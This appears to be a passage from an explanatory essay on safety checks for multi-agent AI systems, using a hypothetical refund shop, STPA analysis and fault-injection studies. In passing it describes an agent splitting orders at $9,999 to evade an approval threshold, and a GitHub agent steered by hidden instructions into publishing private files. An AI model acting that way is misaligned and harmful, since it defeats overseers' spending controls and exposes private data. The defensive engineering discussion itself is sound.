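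Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let *A* be the correct answer, *X* everything the single agent knows and *M* the messages that agents write from *X*. Then

*I*(*A*; *X*) ≥ *I*(*A*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An agent that reads only the messages can't know more about the answer than one that reads everything. The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it reads, and real models don't.

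To test that limitation, they replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, and a chain of agents did better than a single agent. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent still did better. Splitting the work thus seems to help when much of the context is corrupted, but not whenever it contains irrelevant text. The test used one model on one set of questions.

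The theorem has little bearing on least privilege, which deliberately withholds information from agents. Tran and Kiela's agents only answered questions, and the study did not cover safety constraints.

A broader comparison, *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), found that most multi-agent designs did worse than a single agent, though token use was not equal across them. It ran six multi-agent designs and a single agent on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 throughout. It set the same step limit for each agent run and recorded the tokens each design used.

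| System | Correct answers | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,713 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,037 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,023 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 32,987 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,654 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,725 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,635 |

Only EvoAgent, which revises its agents' prompts as it works, beat the single agent. Much of its gain came from one reasoning benchmark, where it scored 94.6% and the single agent scored 78.3%. ChatEval used more than four times the single agent's tokens and still got fewer answers right. In 371 arithmetic problems from one run, its discussions changed 36 answers from right to wrong and only 6 from wrong to right.

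Jarvis, which plans a task and then hands out the pieces, did poorly on these benchmarks but came first on a separate test that involved searching the web and reading files. It answered 46.7% of the questions correctly, using about 332,000 tokens per question, while the single agent answered 37.6% correctly, using about 460,000. Fu and colleagues ran that test only once, but it suggests that dividing a task can both raise accuracy and reduce token use.

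Adding agents can reduce the tokens each agent uses while increasing the total, so low token use per agent doesn't show that the last agent was worth adding. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents that built applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both the tokens per agent and the total increased.

Differences in information can distort a comparison as much as differences in cost. A team may outperform one agent simply because its members searched more sources. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) tried to isolate the effect of coordination by giving five agent layouts the same model, tools and prompt template to forecast 100 real events. The layouts still used different amounts of computation, and no difference between any two remained statistically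 significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A reliable comparison would need many more forecasting questions.

Comparing a split system with a single agent that has the same information isolates how much coordination hurts performance. But under least privilege, the split system's agents have less information than a single agent would. A company choosing between the two therefore also needs to know how the restricted system performs, including the mistakes its restrictions cause.

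### More failures, but smaller ones

All of these experiments measure only how well a system does its task, so they don't test the main safety argument for splitting authority, which is that narrower permissions prevent harm.

In the accounting model, a split system that fails more often than a single agent is still safer if its failures are sufficiently less harmful. The chain of eight agents fails in 10.5% of cases, compared with 10% for one agent, so it breaks even if its average failure does about 4% less harm. With all 28 interfaces, the eight agents fail in 27.5% of cases, and the average harm would have to be about 64% lower to break even.

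Whether splitting lowers total risk in a real system depends on what authority it takes away from each agent. If subagents have the same authority as the main agent, each can do as much damage, so nothing offsets the extra failures they add. If the agent that reads strangers' messages no longer has the refund tool, and the payments software requires independent evidence before issuing a refund, the worst failures may become much rarer.

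Dantuluri and Sundi have come closest so far to measuring how splitting affects total risk. They tested a broker that sharply reduced the number of actions a compromised subagent could reach. But the harm also depends on how damaging the remaining actions are and how often an attack succeeds.

The shop could measure the harm directly by sending the same requests, including fraudulent ones, to a single agent and to the divided system, then comparing the money lost and the number of mistakes. Both would need the same $200 limit and access to delivery records where their permissions allow it. The test would soon show ordinary mistakes but might miss rare disasters. If one request in 10,000 causes a serious loss, a test with 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of finding none.

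## What must oversight of the whole system check?

The refund shop could test each of its agents thousands of times and still refund valid charges, because the mistake over the two kettles appears only when the agents work together. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists the conditions under which engineers can safely study a system one part at a time. The parts must work independently, behave the same alone as together, and have no feedback loops. Engineers must also be able to examine the interactions in pairs and add up the results. These conditions hold for a machine's weight, which is the sum of its parts' weights, but not for the shop's refunds, because each agent's performance depends on what the others report.

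One example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs detected touchdown so that software could shut off the engines. Engineers expected that unfolding the legs would also trigger the sensors, but the software's requirements didn't mention this. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no component had broken.

### Analysing one step of a refund

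Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to anticipate accidents like this one, as well as those that begin with a broken part. An analyst starts with the losses to prevent, such as the shop paying money it doesn't owe, and works out which actions could cause them. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways an action can be unsafe. The table applies them to the payments agent's power to pay customers.

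| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The agent refuses a customer whom the shop really charged twice |
| Taken when unsafe | The agent refunds one of two valid charges |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays before anyone has checked the deliveries |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent keeps crediting a customer for a late delivery after it has arrived |

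The analyst then asks what could cause each of these. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a controller as acting on a model of the situation that it builds from feedback. The lander's software received a touchdown signal, updated its model to show the spacecraft on the ground, and shut off the engines. The payments agent receives a report of two matching charges, treats one as a duplicate and refunds it. To tell a duplicate from a second purchase, it would need to know how many kettles the shop delivered. The analysis therefore leads to the constraint that the payments software must not release a refund for a duplicate charge unless the delivery records support it.

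Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every cause the older methods found and many others, in less time and at lower cost. They advocate the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the evidence. STPA also depends on what the analyst knows. Asking what feedback the payments agent lacks makes an analyst more likely to think of the warehouse, but doesn't guarantee it.

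Something has to enforce the shop's constraints while the agents work. Six kinds of check would cover most of the failures described so far.

### Required facts survive every handoff

Engineers can list the facts each decision depends on. A refund for a duplicate charge needs the order number, both charges and the number of items delivered. Software can then check that every handoff contains these facts and that they match the shop's databases. Checking them against the previous agent's summary instead would only show that the two summaries agree.

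Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, planted faults in messages between agents working on 100 web, software and office tasks. Some faults delayed or removed a message, while others corrupted it or removed part of its content. When a message lost some of its content but remained readable, 76.2% of the resulting failures were silent, meaning they gave no immediate warning. When the final handoff didn't arrive, none of the recorded failures was silent.

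The researchers counted some of these runs as failures even though the final answer was right, because the expected evidence didn't support it. This standard is reasonable for refunds, which shouldn't depend on guesses about a customer's order, even correct ones.

In a smaller experiment, software checked the evidence and fetched it again if something was missing or inconsistent. The success rate rose from 55.6% to 100% for partial messages, and from 50% to 100% for messages with corrupted identifying details. This worked only if the new evidence arrived by a route the fault had not affected. In one layout, the protection rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the original handoff, but none when it also affected the replacement.

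A system can also reach the right result after accepting bad evidence, so checking only the outcome would miss the error. In one test of a layout where evidence reached the final agent by two routes, every run with a fault succeeded, but an agent had accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of them.

Fetching the evidence only when something looked wrong also took 13% to 15% fewer web requests in normal runs than fetching it again every time. But the software can look only for facts on its list. No database field would hold the customer's remark that one kettle was a present, although the payments agent wouldn't need that remark if it had the delivery count.

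### Both sides of an interface share its assumptions

A message can contain every required fact and still mislead. Reid and colleagues imagine an agent that manages an electricity grid and reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. Another agent, which writes public announcements, takes this to mean the problem is fixed and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout.

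Software teams use contract tests to catch some mismatches of this kind. The team that depends on a service writes down examples of the requests it will send and the replies it needs, and the team that runs the service tests each new version against them. In the shop, the finance team could write examples that require amounts in dollars and a stated reason for calling a charge a duplicate. The accounts team would run those examples against each new version of the records agent before releasing it. These tests would catch many of the breaking changes that persisted at Carbon Health, but not a mismatch caused by an assumption that neither team wrote down.

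Gathering the existing assumptions is harder with agents than with ordinary services. *FLARE* (2026) points out that definitions of what agents should do are usually scattered across prompts, descriptions, code comments and configuration files.

Engineers can find some unwritten assumptions by running two systems together. Tang and colleagues did this with Spark and Hive. They wrote 422 values, of which 210 were valid and 212 invalid, and read them back through different combinations of interfaces and storage formats. The tests looked for three problems:

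- Valid data came back changed or not at all.
- A system accepted invalid data without rejecting it or reporting a correction.
- Two interfaces gave different results for the same data.

The 15 discrepancies they found included a format in which Spark could write small whole numbers but not read them back. In another, a number with too many decimal places caused an error in one interface and silently became an empty value in a second. The researchers reported 13 of the discrepancies. Developers acknowledged nine and confirmed two of those as bugs. Eight of the 15 disappeared under non-default settings, but one interface alone has more than 350 settings, so the right combination is hard to find.

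Few of them counted as bugs, which is typical of interface failures. Engineers might have caught the misread zero behind Google's 2020 outage with a similar test, by disconnecting a monitor and watching how the quota system responded.

The shop can't compare prose as exactly as numbers, but it could ask each agent fixed questions about the same case. If a customer writes that she ordered two kettles, and her case passes through other agents before reaching the payments agent, that agent should still be able to answer how many she ordered.

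### Every agent applies the same policy version

To catch policy drift, each agent could attach the version number of its refund policy to every message, and the payments software could reject any request prepared under a different version. The shop should record the model version too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool built around a language model and found hazards that included rules that changed between runs and two outputs that the tool silently attributed to different model versions.

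Version numbers can show that an agent missed an update, but not that two agents interpret the same text differently. To find those differences, the shop could compare its agents much as the Spark and Hive tests compared interfaces. After every change, it would give all its agents the same borderline cases, such as a complaint made 20 days after a purchase under the 14-day rule. If the intake agent promises a refund and the payments agent refuses it, the engineers will have found the disagreement before a customer does. They would need to repeat each case several times because the agents' answers can vary by chance.

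Reid and colleagues recommend retesting any agent that receives a software update, including a new model version. Retesting that agent alone wouldn't be enough, because the other agents may have relied on how the old version behaved.

### Totals across agents respect shared limits

In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a retailer has one agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the money tied up in inventory. The budget agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, and the stocking agent responds by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. Every purchase stays below the threshold, but the company spends more than it intended and loses its bulk discounts.

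A total by supplier and month would reveal this, but a better check on individual orders would not. The shop could also add up refunds by order, customer and day. Fraud that doesn't show up in one total may show up in another. For example, a fraudster with ten accounts could stay within the limit for each customer.

Limits on total spending must also hold when agents act at the same time, so the software should reserve the money before each payment, as in *Token Budgets*. Engineers can test this by sending several requests at once.

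Agents can use up permissions as well as money. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an approval that an agent uses twice. A manager's approval of one $400 refund doesn't cover a second, so the software should cancel an approval as soon as an agent uses it.

### The combined outcome stays within bounds

Some harmful combinations of actions don't involve a total. Suppose one agent sends a replacement for a customer's broken kettle while another refunds the purchase. Either response is fair on its own, but the customer should not receive both. To catch this, a check has to cover everything the shop has done about the order.

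In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to write rules for harmful combinations of permitted actions. In their example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting because it clashes with the user's medical appointment, then reveals what the appointment is for when it explains the change to colleagues. The agent had permission to read the calendar and to send emails, and neither action is harmful alone.

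The analysis leads to two rules that software can check. Private details of an event must not reach anyone who isn't attending it, and each change to an event must be followed directly by one email to every attendee. Software outside the agent would check each tool call before it runs, so enforcement wouldn't depend on the agent's compliance.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the calendar system, not on a working agent. An automated search quickly found ways for private data to leak when the model lacked the rules. With the rules in place, the search found no leaks in the sequences it examined, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The result holds only if every piece of data has the correct privacy label.

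In another cited case, hidden instructions caused an agent on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to read files from a private project and publish them in a public one. Splitting the job between a reading agent and a publishing agent would not have prevented this if the first could pass the files to the second. A check on the whole path from the private project to the public one would have prevented it, as long as the check identified the files as private.

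Rules about the order of actions have a similar limitation. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* describes an external check that can stop an agent from releasing software before the tests and approval are complete. The check would not stop a permitted action whose text contains a secret.

### Every duty has an owner

A written list of duties would show whether anyone is assigned to confirm a duplicate charge. For each duty, the shop could name the agent, program or person responsible and say what happens if they don't respond.

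Nechepurenko and Shuvalov propose writing such arrangements down separately from the agents' own instructions. Their specification of how agents coordinate has seven parts:

1. which agents exist, and what they receive and produce
2. who can send messages to whom
3. who makes each decision
4. when agents act
5. how the system combines their outputs
6. when the work ends
7. what happens when an agent fails or agents keep disagreeing

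They note that developers usually leave the last part implicit. With a written specification, an engineer could see that nobody owns the delivery check, and could trace each refund to the agent that approved it.

It is less clear whether engineers can predict failures from such a specification. Before their forecasting experiment, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted how five layouts would differ in two kinds of error. By their count, three predictions held, one of them only partly. They expected the orchestrator to be well calibrated, meaning that events it rated 70% likely would happen about 70% of the time, but its calibration was among the worst of the five. Engineers can therefore use a complete list of owners to find a missing duty, but not to tell whether an owner will perform its duty well.

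### Planting faults to test the checks

The shop can test its checks by causing the failures they are supposed to catch. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 types of fault in three multi-agent systems by changing the agents' instructions, rewriting their outputs or misdirecting their messages. The systems were MetaGPT, which wrote code; Table-Critic, which answered questions about tables; and Camel, which shopped on a simulated website. Each ran on either GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3.

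The robustness score for a fault is

*RS* = *N*(fault) / *N*(base)

where *N*(base) is the number of tasks the system completed without faults, and *N*(fault) is the number it completed with the fault. When Jia and colleagues gave agents conflicting roles, MetaGPT scored between 24% and 32%, Camel between 61% and 70%, and Table-Critic between 79% and 91%. Table-Critic has an agent that judges each answer and sends mistakes back for correction, while MetaGPT passes work along a fixed sequence. But duplicated and misdirected messages hardly affected MetaGPT, which scored above 93% because ordinary software filtered them out.

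The comparison between systems is rough because they did different tasks. Each task also ran only once per condition, so a system could fail a task the second time by chance. This matters most for Camel, which completed only 33% to 38% of its tasks without any faults.

In one test of Table-Critic, researchers told the judging agent to trust the answers unconditionally, then planted errors in them. The score fell to 6.3% with GPT-5 but was 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3, which often ignored the instruction and challenged the answers anyway. A company can't rely on a model to ignore its instructions, so a single sentence can disable a reviewing agent. The shop could cause the same failure by telling its payments agent to treat the records agent's reports as final, perhaps to avoid needless questions. Engineers should therefore plant a known error after every change to the instructions to check that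 the reviewing agent still catches it.

Jia and colleagues also measured how often a system reacted to a fault, how often the reaction fixed it, and how often the task then succeeded. The shop could use these measures to find where a check breaks down. A payments agent that never questions a false duplicate needs a different repair from one that asks about it but has no access to the delivery records.

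Such tests still take a lot of work. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that inserts faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. The tool records paired logs, one with the fault and one without, but engineers have to compare them themselves.

### From simulation to full use

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe six ways groups of agents fail. The table pairs each of their examples with the check that seems most likely to catch it.

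| Failure mode | Example | Most relevant check |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | An agent misreads 10.5K units as 105K, and others order materials and trucks to match | Facts compared with the source |
| Communication failures | Two agents understand "stable" differently | Shared assumptions |
| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud detectors built on one model miss the same scheme | None |
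| Conformity bias | Agents planning a product launch all follow the first one's preference | None |
| Deficient theory of mind (a poor grasp of what other agents know or will do) | One agent stocks up for a surge in demand while another raises prices and ends it | Combined outcome |
| Mixed motives | An agent splits orders to avoid an approval | Totals |

The six checks are weakest when agents share a mistake, because every handoff can still be complete and consistent. Catching it requires evidence from outside the group, such as delivery records or a person's judgment.

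Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing: simple simulations, a realistic but isolated environment, a limited pilot, and full use with continued monitoring. Each stage exposes the company to more potential harm, so engineers should investigate any surprising result before moving on. A pilot can give false reassurance because companies tend to supervise pilots closely, and the supervisors may quietly fix coordination problems that would cause harm later.

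Because simulations leave things out, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If the shop's simulated agents make bad refunds in 1% of cases and its engineers choose a factor of three, they should plan for 3%. The factor is a matter of judgment, and should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. It can't account for a failure that never appears in the simulation, because multiplying a rate of zero still gives zero. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues recommend creating difficult conditions, such as contradictory goals or a malfunctioning agent.

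### The danger of an overseer that sees everything

The main objection to checking the whole system is that it could restore the concentration of authority that splitting was meant to remove. The shop divided the work so that no single agent would read strangers' messages, see private records and control money. An agent that checked everything would do the first two, and if it could also approve refunds, it would do all three. Anyone who tricked it could gain more than by tricking the payments agent. It would also have to read so much that its performance might suffer.

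One reply is to give the overseer read-only access, so that it could examine refunds but not issue them. But reading is still a form of authority, and AuthorityLens counts access to private files as an outcome for this reason. The overseer could also gain indirect control over refunds if the payments agent followed all its recommendations, as that agent does with the intake agent's requests. The shop could limit this control by letting the overseer put a refund on hold but never release one. A faulty overseer could then delay every refund, which would be harmful but easier to reverse than paying thieves.

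Another reply is to replace the single overseer with narrow automatic checks. The program that adds up refunds needs order numbers and amounts, but not customers' messages. The one that checks deliveries needs only an order number and the number of items. Neither has to be a language model, so a cleverly worded complaint can't persuade it. Doshi and colleagues sort the rules for such programs into four groups, which in the shop might look like this:

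- **Block:** Refuse any refund larger than what the customer paid.
- **Require:** Record every refund in the shared total.
- **Allow:** Pay for a duplicate charge if the delivery records confirm it.
- **Ask:** Send the case to a person if the delivery records are missing.

Narrow checks take work to maintain because someone has to label which data is private and which sources are trustworthy, and the Model Context Protocol makes such labels optional. The checks also miss any dependency that nobody has listed. Some authority remains concentrated too, because whoever can edit the rules can change what every agent may do. The shop could require two teams to approve each edit, but corrections would then take longer.

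A third reply is to make a person responsible for the combined result and let them change any team's instructions. That person could settle conflicts between the customer-service and finance teams, which no automatic check can do. But Doshi and colleagues warn that people stop reading confirmation requests carefully when they receive too many, so the automatic checks have to handle most cases.

The person responsible also needs records clear enough to follow. Reid and colleagues propose planting an error in a simulation, showing a manager the plans that result, and timing how long the manager takes to trace them to the error. For the kettle refund, the manager would have to trace a normal-looking $60 payment to a report of two matching charges, and then to a warehouse database that none of the agents had opened.
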